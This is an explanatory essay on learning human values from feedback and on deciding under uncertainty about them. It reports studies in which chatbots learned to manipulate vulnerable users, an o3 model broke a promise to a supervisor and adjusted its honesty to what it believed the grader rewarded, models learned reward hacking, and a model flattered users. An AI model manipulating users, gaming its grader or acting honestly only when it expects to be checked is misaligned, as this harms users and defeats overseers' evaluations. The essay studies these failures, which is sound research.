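Training on user feedback can produce manipulation even when it would work on only a few people. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others properly. A developer who looked at a random sample of conversations would mostly have seen good behaviour. Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real people, and the vulnerable ones may be easier to recognise.

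The largest study of real conversations found that such problems were rare but popular with users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between the public and Claude. They looked for potential disempowerment, such as when the AI confirms a user's belief that others are persecuting them, passes definite moral judgement on someone the user knows, or writes an emotional message that the user seems to send word for word. Severe potential for disempowerment appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but it was more common in those about relationships and lifestyle, and it increased over time.

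Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term preferences and long-term empowerment may conflict. The study does not show that Claude changed these users, because people who already wanted someone to agree with them may have sought out such conversations and rated them highly. Under either explanation, the correlation is a problem for a developer who trains on ratings, because the training would favour more conversations of this kind.

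Even if the assistant knew Ruth's values exactly at every moment, it could still change them into values that are easier to satisfy. To rule that out, its developers would have to decide that her current values should govern attempts to change her. They could make the same decision about her approval, by asking whether she would endorse the plan before the assistant has influenced her.

### Models that aim for the grade

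Training on approval can also affect what a model pursues. A grader is anything that scores a model's work, such as a reward model or a set of automated tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number, but stray text in the request mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

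A model can seek reward without reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that could cheat to pass a program's tests but writes the program properly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the cheating. The model behaves well only because of what it expects the grader to reward.

Ordinary tests cannot distinguish a reward-seeking model from one that does what its developers intend, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and the model's developers or users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.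 If each copy wrote code in the style it believed the grader preferred, that was evidence of reward-seeking.

The documents needed to contrast the grader's preferences with someone else's. In early trials with documents about only one party's preferences, models trained to please someone else often inferred that this person wanted the same thing. The researchers then tested the improved method on three models they had trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly showed whom each model had learned to please.

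They then studied o3 at several stages of a training run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

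| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version was more honest than the early one when it predicted that the grader would favour honesty, so an honesty test that it identified as a test could have given a reassuring result.

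Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues report that after the open model gpt-oss-120b learned reward hacking, it had a gap of 86 points on a question of coding style, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Kimi K2.5, which was also trained to cheat, changed much less.

These results may not apply to all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The amount or type of training may explain the difference. The ultimate goal of the o3 versions is also unclear. A model might pursue high scores for their own sake or to avoid being retrained, and Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish between these goals. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* includes the comment that the correct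 interpretation of o3's reasoning is "we can't tell what it is".

Scoring answers by Ruth's true values would not remove this problem. A model that aimed to help her and one that aimed for high grades would earn the same scores in training, and would behave differently only when the grader was absent or mistaken. Developers who identified her values would know what to reward, but that would not determine which goal the model learned.

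The essay *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. To illustrate, suppose a language model makes 10,000 practice attempts. If these are spread over ten kinds of task, the model gets 1,000 attempts to learn the tricks of each. With 1,000 kinds of task, it gets only ten attempts at each, but all 10,000 could still reinforce a habit of working out what the grader will reward.

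The essay assumes that reasoning about reward gives a model some advantage at the start and carries over to new tasks at least as well as other skills do. It describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, and readers raised further objections. For example, reasoning about the grader takes effort that a model could spend on the task, and arithmetic is useful in many environments without being a form of reward-seeking. Working out what the user wants would also be useful in many environments, so varied training might strengthen that habit instead, especially if graders seldom reward anything else.

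Most arguments about which traits training favours are still qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning, so that these arguments can be compared and tested more easily.

### What reduces these failures

Supporters of approval-directed agents reply with Demski's distinction between choosing an action by its predicted approval and steering the world towards high ratings. The distinction matters most for attempts to change the person, since Ruth's present judgement would count against them. In the MONA experiments, agents stopped gaming later rewards when training gave them no credit for those rewards, which provides some evidence for the distinction. But the assistant would still select the harmful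 answer with a predicted score of +10, because that takes only a single step, and a false answer could still win approval immediately.

Some supporters add that errors in predicted approval should make an agent less useful rather than dangerous. That is plausible when the agent chooses among a few ordinary actions, because a random error is unlikely to make it pick a disastrous one. The example of the 10,000 answers shows that this becomes less plausible as the agent considers more options.

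Better-informed overseers can help when people would otherwise be misled. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two language models argued for different answers to questions about stories that they could read but the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help, and language model judges improved from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges find the truth, whereas persuasiveness had the opposite effect in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where nobody argued against the model. However, the debates were about questions with known answers, and a debate about what is good for Ruth would have no known answer to check the judges' decision against.

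Limiting optimisation reduces the damage from wrong forecasts. In the experiments on overoptimisation, the true score improved at first and fell only later. Stopping early keeps most of the gain, but knowing when to stop requires some measure of the true score. Limits give less protection when raters prefer bad answers, because even a little optimisation then moves the system in the wrong direction.

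Fresh feedback corrects wrong forecasts more directly. If the company showed Ruth the harmful answer before relying on its score, her rating of −10 would correct the predictor. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested a reward model that learned only from clips collected at the start of training. An agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same rally endlessly.

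Fresh feedback does not help when the people giving it share the mistake. The thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI added in 2025 came from current users judging current answers, and they contributed to the model's flattery. New feedback may also teach a reward-seeking model only what the grader now checks. OpenAI's users did eventually provide the correction by complaining about the model's overall behaviour, which they could not do by rating single answers.

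## Whose endorsement, given under what conditions, should be predicted?

A forecast of the thumbs-up ratings for OpenAI's flattering model and a forecast of the later complaints could both have been accurate, yet they would have supported opposite decisions. A developer predicting endorsement therefore still has to decide whose endorsement to predict, when those people give it, and how much they know at the time.

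### Three verdicts on a glass of milk

*Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves milk. He doesn't realise he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while clear fluids would soon make him better.

An assistant that predicts Lonnie's immediate approval will order the milk. This prediction is the easiest to check because he can rate the order at once, but his rating will reflect his mistake.

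His verdict the next morning should be better informed, though he may wrongly blame the heat for his stomach ache. If he drank the milk, he can still only guess what he would have thought of the water. A company with thousands of such customers could randomly offer some milk and others water, then compare their verdicts. That works for drinks, but Ruth would have to wait years to learn how her snacks had affected her eyesight.

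If Lonnie had full information and plenty of time to reflect, his answer would not have these faults, but nobody ever hears that answer.

Railton describes this last verdict by imagining Lonnie-Plus, who reasons without error and has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if he were about to take Lonnie's place, and answers that it would be clear fluids. He doesn't ask what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, because the two have different needs. For example, Lonnie-Plus wants no more information, since he already has it all, but Lonnie badly needs some. Railton holds that what is good for someone is roughly what they would want themselves to seek if they knew what they were doing.

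In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999) proposes that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which for him means imagining it as fully as possible. He notes that the definition has to say which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan, 2012) takes up the question of who "we" are, and asks what the theory should say if people would value different things under ideal conditions. If Ruth would value independence above everything under those conditions, and her sister would value family, the theory gives no single answer for a system that serves them both.

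### Good because endorsed, or endorsed because good?

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. We can similarly ask whether people would endorse something because it is good, or whether it is good because they would endorse it. The answer affects how much recovering human values differs from predicting what people would endorse.

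On Lewis's theory, our response under ideal conditions is what makes something a value. Predicting that response perfectly would therefore mean knowing values perfectly, so recovering values and predicting ideal endorsement would be the same goal. Predicting how someone will rate an answer tonight would be only a rough guide to what they would endorse under ideal conditions. Lewis admits that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that other things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, which is awkward for anyone building a system that can change people's dispositions.

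Railton argues that Lonnie-Plus wants Lonnie to drink water because of facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances, and that those facts, rather than Lonnie-Plus's desire, make water good for him. He compares this with radioactive decay. An ideally informed physicist might give a certain decay event a probability of one fifth, but the event has that probability because of the laws of physics, not because of the physicist's belief.

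If Railton is right, an assistant can study dehydration instead of simulating Lonnie-Plus, and can look for evidence other than verdicts. Tad, another dehydrated traveller, wants clear fluids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Railton's explanation is that Tad's wants fitted his interests better. Recovery and lasting satisfaction would then count as evidence about values, so Christiano was too quick to treat claims about values as uncheckable. This assumes that Lonnie-Plus would care about Lonnie's well-being. Railton expects that of nearly everyone, but Lonnie's behaviour can't prove it.

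Other philosophers think that some things are good whether or not anyone would endorse them. If they are right, even ideal endorsement is only evidence of what is good, and a system that predicted it perfectly could still act wrongly. A developer who held this view might still predict endorsement for lack of a better method, but would choose the conditions under which people judge most reliably.

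The philosopher David Enoch argues that anyone who idealises endorsement is already treating it as a guide to something independent of it. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) sets out Enoch's argument and replies to it. Enoch compares idealisation to putting a fresh battery in a watch. We do that because the watch is supposed to track the time, which does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would be no defect. Similarly, if our desires make things good, it is hard to see why we should improve them before consulting them. Enoch concludes that people who idealise need some other reason for it, and that getting plausible answers is not enough.

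Sobel answers that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. Someone testing which ice cream a person likes best might vary the order of tasting and have them rinse their mouth between flavours. These precautions make sense even though only the person's own liking makes a flavour their favourite. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

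Whoever is right, the argument suggests that developers could test whether each change they make to the imagined Ruth gives her a better idea of her options. Telling her what diabetes does to the eyes, or letting her taste the fruit, does this, but making her more disciplined does not. A company that kept adding such traits until the forecast came out in favour of fruit would be relying on its own opinion of what is good for her.

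People often talk as though they could be wrong about their own values. The essay *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* describes someone who enjoys escamoles, a Mexican dish, is disgusted to hear that it consists of ant larvae, and then learns that it is healthy. On reflection, they attribute the disgust to an automatic aversion to insects and discount it. The essay concludes that we hold beliefs about our values and revise them with new evidence. On this view, what a person endorses is their latest estimate of their values. Lewis could also accept the story, and say that the eater had been wrong about what they would value once they knew the dish better.

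### Can anyone be fully informed?

One of Connie Rosati's two objections to ideal advisers such as Lonnie-Plus, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), is that the adviser may have no authority over the person. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand fully how this affects them, and may want her to stop. But if she lacks that empathy, she may have no more reason to listen than a person who hates chocolate has to order the dessert that a chocolate-loving version of them would choose.

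Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. Choosing between a life of close attention to others and one of stubborn insensitivity means choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate both lives from the inside, the adviser would have to change character so completely that they would have no settled personality on which to base a preference.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had already called the approach "unworkable", although he later defended the reasons for idealising. The writer gwern summarises the argument in *Against utilitarianism*. Some experiences teach things that a person cannot learn any other way, so the judge has to live each possible life. A judge who remembers earlier lives will not experience later ones as a newcomer would, but one who forgets each life before starting the next ends up with verdicts that may conflict and no agreed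 way to combine them.

The summary's reply is that Sobel's argument requires a judge who never makes a mistake, a standard no method of judging could meet. A commenter adds that if some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and others would recommend a different one, we can say neither life is better.

Norlin points out that Rosati's objections apply only to full information. Rosati might accept a theory based on what a person would want when calm and aware of the information available to them. That is also a much better target for a predictor, because a company can never interview Ruth-Plus, but it can wait until Ruth is calm, give her a dietitian's summary and ask her what she wants.

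### Predicting a reflection that never happens

Ruth's policy includes what she would say after a month with doctors and books, so unlimited data would identify that answer. Ruth-Plus, with unlimited imagination, is a different reasoner. Ruth's policy does not determine what Ruth-Plus would say until someone specifies how to enlarge Ruth's mind, and different ways of enlarging it might produce different answers.

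Railton thinks the answer may still be fairly definite. We are confident that Lonnie would drop his wish for milk if he learned one more fact, and many small changes like this might add up to full information. He grants that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't matter, which he calls a big "if". He also observes that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, so all of a person's beliefs together might determine most of their desires, though he hedges this claim too.

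Any forecast of long reflection has to extrapolate in this way. Suppose Ruth rates late-night chips at 0.8 on the spot, 0.6 after an hour's thought and 0.5 after two hours. If each further hour moves her rating half as far as the one before, it will settle at 0.4. But the same three ratings also fit a curve that falls to zero, and another that climbs again once she has thought about people who gave up every pleasure for their health. Collecting a thousand more of her ratings at the two-hour mark would not tell us which curve is right.

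Besides paying some customers to reflect for longer, the company could test Railton's first condition by having half of them hear from a dietitian before a chef, and the other half from the chef first. If the two groups reached different views, there would be no single informed verdict to predict, and the company should forecast a range. Railton also warns that informing people, or just asking them to reflect, can change the preferences we are trying to measure.

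### Judging welfare from choices alone

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a measure of welfare that uses only people's choices, without imagining a judge. Roughly, x is better for someone than y if they never choose y when x is available. According to *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, this avoids "potentially unverifiable assumptions" about the objectives behind people's choices.

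Suppose Ruth picks fruit over chips at breakfast and chips over fruit at night, and never picks nuts when either of the others is on offer. By Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, fruit and chips are both better for her than nuts, so an assistant can rule out nuts. But the criterion cannot rank fruit against chips, and Bernheim and Rangel concede that it is "not universally discerning". They prove that, under weak assumptions, its rankings never form a cycle. They also prove that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling a person's choice.

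The criterion gives no guidance where Ruth most needs help, and it would give none for the grocery shoppers who swapped fruit for something else at the door. More data can only reduce the guidance it gives. A single order of nuts in ten years would remove nuts from the bottom of the ranking, and a noisily rational person will eventually choose every option at least once.

Bernheim and Rangel allow refinements that set aside choices made by mistake. If Ruth misread a label, most people would agree to ignore that order. If we set aside every order she places after ten o'clock, the remaining orders favor fruit, but we have assumed she is impaired at that hour, when she might just be relaxed.

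### Sixty against forty

Ruth's snacks mostly affect Ruth, but a rule about which questions a chatbot answers affects everyone who uses it. Suppose 60% of users prefer rule A by 1 unit of welfare, and 40% prefer rule B by 5 units. A perfect forecast of a vote says that A will win. The average gain from choosing A over B is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

so B is better on average by 1.4 units. The forecast fails to show this because a vote doesn't record how much people care. Someone could still defend A on the grounds that everyone should have an equal say. Choosing between the vote and the average requires a normative assumption, and so does the idea that we can add up different people's welfare at all.

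Noisy comparisons reflect strength of preference to some extent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, members of the majority would pick A 73% of the time and members of the minority 0.7% of the time. A would win only 44% of all comparisons, so a reward model trained on them would favour B. But this result depends on how noisy people's choices are and how strong their preferences are.

| Majority prefers A by | Minority prefers B by | Noise in choices | Share of comparisons A wins | Better on average |
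|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | None | 60% | B, by 1.4 |
| 1 | 5 | Bradley-Terry | 44% | B, by 1.4 |
| 1 | 5 | A fifth as much | 60% | B, by 1.4 |
| 3 | 5 | Bradley-Terry | 57% | B, by 0.2 |

With less noise, both groups almost always choose the option they prefer, so the comparisons again amount to a vote. In the last row, A wins because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens out. A person who prefers B by 5 units already picks it more than 99% of the time, so caring ten times as much would barely change their answers.

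Even when the reward model scores the right rule higher, it gets the size of the gap wrong. The 44% share implies that B is ahead by 0.24, not 1.4, and could equally come from a population in which everyone slightly prefers B or from one that is deeply divided.

In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied preference learning with hidden context, their term for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who is choosing. They proved that standard preference learning then ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each answer by how often it would beat the alternatives. The ranking can therefore depend on which other answers people compared. They suggest estimating a spread of scores for each answer, since a wide spread can warn developers that people disagree.

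The company could recover the 1 and the 5 only if it knew which answers came from the same person, asked each person many times, and assumed that everyone's answers are equally noisy. It would need that assumption because someone with a strong preference who answers carelessly can produce the same record as someone with a weak preference who answers carefully.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that asking people to choose the best of three answers can show whether those who like one answer also tend to like another, whereas comparisons of two answers cannot. Suppose a chatbot has two nearly identical plain answers and one technical answer, and people split evenly on every pair. This could happen whether or not the people who like one plain answer also like the other. If they do, about half of people will choose the technical answer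 as the best of the three. If tastes for the three answers are unrelated, a third will.

A developer can learn from this which tastes go together, but not who would gain most. If people choose without error, multiplying one person's scores by a hundred would not change any of that person's choices.

In 2025, Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang measured how much welfare such methods can lose. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average welfare divided by the average the method delivers, in the worst case. They assume that each person's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry model, with welfare on a fixed scale. The parameter β measures how sharply choices respond to differences in welfare. No method can guarantee a distortion much below β/2. One method, which looks for a policy that at least ties with any other in a head-to-head vote, comes close to that limit. Ordinary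 training from human feedback can have a distortion of about β or more, and with the usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. The guarantees weaken as people become more decisive, for the same reason that A wins in the third row of the table.

### When preferences change

People's choices also change over time, sometimes because they are finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. The viewer's preferences are fixed, but the viewer doesn't know them yet.

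If an observer can assume only that the viewer's average regret shrinks towards zero, the observer can still learn which kind of film is best for the viewer by always guessing the viewer's last choice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the total loss from these guesses exceeds the viewer's own by at most 1. They also prove that no method can guarantee to learn more from this assumption alone, such as how much better thrillers are than comedies. The observer can estimate the scores themselves, up to a constant, if the viewer's choices stay noisy in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes while the viewer's beliefs about films approach the truth.

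Preferences can also change, sometimes because of the choice itself. Suppose Ruth is wondering whether to move to the country. If she moves, she will rate country life at 7 and city life at 5. If she stays, she will rate city life at 8 and country life at 4. She will be glad of her decision either way, so a perfect forecast of her later approval would support either choice.

The same problem arises for a theory that says the better life is the one Ruth prefers, because she would prefer the country if she moved and the city if she stayed. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, the philosopher Krister Bykvist argues that we should give up that theory and count only how she would feel about each life while leading it. She would rate the country 7 if she moved and the city 8 if she stayed, so she should stay. But this works only if a 7 means the same from the Ruth who moved as from the Ruth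 who stayed, which is as hard to establish as it is for two different people. Asking either Ruth which life she prefers would not show whether their ratings are comparable.

### Choosing for patients who cannot speak

Doctors already have to act on predicted endorsement when a patient is unconscious, and they often ask relatives what the patient would have chosen. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler pooled 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and their relatives or other representatives tried to guess their answers. The representatives were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had picked them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

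These results led Wendler and others to propose a patient preference predictor, an algorithm that would estimate a patient's wishes from what similar people say they want. In 2007 the same three researchers tested a simple rule of treating patients who had at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate. The rule predicted patients' wishes about as accurately as their representatives did. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personal version, a language model trained on material such as the patient's own writing.

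These accuracy figures compare forecasts with what people said about hypothetical illnesses. Many people who become disabled rate their lives more highly than they would have expected, so a forecast that accurately predicts what someone says beforehand might not match what they would say after living with the condition.

Critics also argue that doctors who act on a correct prediction may still fail to respect the patient. Suppose an algorithm predicts that an elderly woman would refuse a ventilator, because most women of her age and religion do. The prediction is correct, but her reason is that she watched her husband spend his last months on one. If the doctors withheld the ventilator because of the prediction, they would be doing what she wanted without considering what mattered to her. In 2018 the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compared this to an old legal problem, whether a court may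 rule against someone on statistical evidence alone.

Her reasons also affect how far the forecast can be trusted. If she dreaded spending months on a ventilator, she might still accept one for three days after an operation. An algorithm that knew only her age and religion could miss that difference. When the forecast is right, though, the complaint is only about respect. A personal predictor could write out reasons in her style, but they might be neither her actual reasons nor the basis of its forecast.

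Defenders of the algorithm reply that relatives are guessing too, and are often wrong. They add that a patient may care more about getting the treatment she wants than about how the doctors work out what it is. She could ask in advance for the most accurate method available. But if she had asked for her daughter to decide, knowing that her daughter might guess wrong, the doctors would not be entitled to overrule the daughter because the algorithm has a better record.

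## How should a system act when many accounts of human values fit the evidence?

A doctor who cannot tell what an unconscious patient wants must still decide whether to treat her. An AI system that is similarly unsure of a person's values can consider every account of them that fits the evidence and look for an action with acceptable results under all of them. It then doesn't have to rely on a single inferred reward function or treat its prediction of what the person would endorse as final.

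### Four rules for one decision

The assistant is preparing Ruth's next grocery order in the week after her diagnosis. Two accounts of her values fit everything it knows about her. On the health account, she cares most about her health and has been giving in to temptation. On the enjoyment account, she cares most about enjoying her food and hates being managed. The assistant can replace all her snacks (A), send her usual order (B), or replace the snacks but let her restore them with one tap (C).

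| Action | Value on the health account | Value on the enjoyment account | Worst result | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: replace all snacks | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| B: send the usual order | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| C: replace, with one-tap undo | 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 |

A very cautious assistant would act only where all the accounts agree. If one shop sold the same oats for less, the cheaper oats would be better on both accounts, so the assistant could switch shops. Among the snacks, A is best on one account and B on the other, so this rule gives no recommendation and the assistant has to use a default.

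The worst-case rule, which economists call maximin, picks the action whose worst result is best. That is B, which is worth 3 whatever Ruth's values are. The minimax-regret rule measures how far each action falls short of the best one on each account, and picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. That is C, which falls 2 short of A on the health account and 2 short of B on the enjoyment account. Every other action falls more than 2 short on at least one account.

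The last rule needs a prior, which is the probability the assistant assigns to each account at the outset. With even odds, A has the highest average, and it stays highest as long as the health account has a probability above one third. Below two sevenths, B has the highest average, and between two sevenths and one third, C does.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the assistant can ask Ruth which account is right, and she answers correctly, but the interruption reduces the value of the outcome by 1. The assistant then chooses the better of A and B, for a net value of 9 if the health account is right or 2 if the enjoyment account is right. Asking has a regret of 1 in either case and an average value of 5.5, so it does better than all three actions on both measures.

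Asking is a mistake under the worst-case rule, because its worst result is 2 and B's is 3. Only the enjoyment account counts under this rule, and on that account the assistant would have sent the usual order anyway, so the question just annoys Ruth.

Ruth may also answer wrongly. If the odds are even and her answer is right 80% of the time, asking has an average value of 4.5, less than A's 5. Asking is better than A only if she is right more than 90% of the time.

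If both accounts predict the same answer to a question, asking it lowers the payoff by 1 and doesn't help the system choose between them. For example, no question can distinguish the tempted dieter from her exact opposite, because both accounts fit everything Ruth would do, including how she would answer.

### Decisions that more data cannot settle

Economists face the same choice when data only partially identify the effects of a government programme. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) traces work on such decisions back to papers Charles Manski published from 2000 onwards. In *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022), Manski sets out the averaging, worst-case and regret rules for a decision-maker who already knows everything the available kind of data could reveal.

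With only two actions and no clear winner, Manski shows that the regret rule always randomises. Suppose Ruth's assistant can't offer the one-tap undo. A could beat B by as much as 7, and B could beat A by as much as 3. The rule then chooses B with probability

3 / (7 + 3) = 0.3

and A otherwise. The expected regret is 2.1 on either account, compared with 3 for always choosing A. A company with many customers like Ruth could instead send B to 30% of them. Once C is available its regret of 2 is lower still, and the assistant doesn't need to toss a coin.

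Real decision-makers also have limited data, so they are unsure of the boundaries of the identified set. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, take the largest regret over everything that no amount of data could settle, and average over the errors that more data would reduce.

Christensen and colleagues apply this to a job-training programme that 14 randomised studies have tested elsewhere. Suppose the studies imply that the programme would change employment in a new place by between −2 and +5 percentage points. Running it could lead to a regret of at most 2 points, and cancelling it could lead to a regret of up to 5, so the programme should run. Christensen and colleagues repeat this calculation for many plausible versions of the 14 estimates and average the results. For some groups of young Germans, this method gave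 a different recommendation from a simpler rule that treats the estimates as exact.

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, show that the standard criteria may do little to narrow the choice of decision rule. In a broad class of problems with normally distributed estimates, they prove that no rule is dominated, because each does better than any given rival in some possible state of the world. The worst-case rule keeps the status quo regardless of the data. When the identified set is wide enough, infinitely many rules achieve the smallest possible maximum regret. All of these rules randomise for some data, and they can recommend different policies on the same evidence. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest using the one that randomises least.

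### Assistance games

An assistance game models a person and an assistant who act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the person knows. The assistant starts with a prior over possible reward functions and updates it as it watches the person. In effect, it follows the averaging rule, and it can also ask the person questions. Its score depends on the true reward rather than the person's rating, so it gains nothing by fooling the person.

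Most earlier assistance games had only a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistance game in the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house from a plan the assistant cannot see. Both gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose 1 point for each mistake.

A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this game because the assistant placed mostly wrong blocks early in training and so learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the plan and the person's next moves, and a search procedure uses those predictions to choose what to build.

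Laidlaw and colleagues first tested the assistants with a simulated person:

| Assistant | Building actions by the person | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | none |
| Trained to imitate an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

With real participants, AssistanceZero again reduced the number of actions people needed. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that AssistanceZero often removed the remaining misplaced blocks after they broke one or two.

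The assistant can learn from people's actions only if it has a reasonable model of how they act, and this is again the problem of the unknown planner. Two models that assumed people build almost perfectly finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Laidlaw and colleagues' model, which combined planning with imitation of five recorded players, came much closer, at 26%.

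Their participants also had a plan in front of them, so there was a true goal to infer and score against, whereas Ruth has no such plan. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest writing descriptions of many tasks and having a second language model judge whether the assistant completed each one. Because that judge would see the full description, it would be harder to mislead than a user who sees only the answer. But the assistant would then be optimising for a predicted judgement.

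### Inverse reward design

Developers often write a reward function by hand and forget something. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour there:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × true reward earned in training)

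Here β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass, and tests it on a map with no other terrain. The robot then meets lava. Every possible reward for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the test map, so the written reward is no evidence that lava is safe. The robot samples many reward functions that fit the evidence and plans for the worst of them, which takes it around the lava. In simulations this worked even when the robot had no sensor reading that meant "lava", though it worked less well when a classifier had first sorted the terrain into familiar types.

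The robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if nobody had mentioned gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that using the method well would depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions.

They also found that worst-case planning gives arbitrary results until someone fixes a reference point. In Ruth's table, adding 10 to every value on the enjoyment account doesn't change her preferences on that account. But A's worst result is now 10, B's is 3 and C's is 8, so the worst-case rule switches from B to A. The regret rule still picks C, because the added constant cancels.

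The obvious remedy is to set one action to zero on every account and measure the others against it, but the worst-case rule then picks whichever action the designer made the reference, because no other action beats it on both accounts. If the usual order is zero, A is worth 7 or −3 and C is worth 5 or −2, so the rule picks the usual order. If C is zero, A is worth 2 or −1 and the usual order is worth −5 or 2, so the rule picks C. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points for their robot. The robot's average behaviour in training worked best, but they expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

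### Pessimistic reward models

For a chatbot, developers can approximate the identified set by training several reward models, called an ensemble, on people's comparisons. The models should agree where the comparisons settle the score and may differ elsewhere. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of combining their scores are versions of one formula:

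cautious score = −β log(average of e^(−r/β))

where r is each model's score and β now sets how little caution to apply. Suppose eight of ten models give an answer 5 and two give it −5. With β at 100 the cautious score is 2.9, close to the plain average of 3. With β at 5 it is 0.9, with β at 1 it is −3.4, and as β approaches zero it falls to the worst score, −5.

A popular shortcut subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami and colleagues show that the shortcut is exact if the scores follow a bell curve. The scores in the example don't, and with β at 1 the shortcut gives −5.9, which is lower than the score from any of the ten models. Taking the worst score can do worse than taking the average when the ensemble is small or its members make similar mistakes.

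The main weakness of ensembles is that their models make similar mistakes. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) calculate how many independent models an ensemble is equivalent to. If the models' errors have an average correlation of 0.5, ten models are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under 2.

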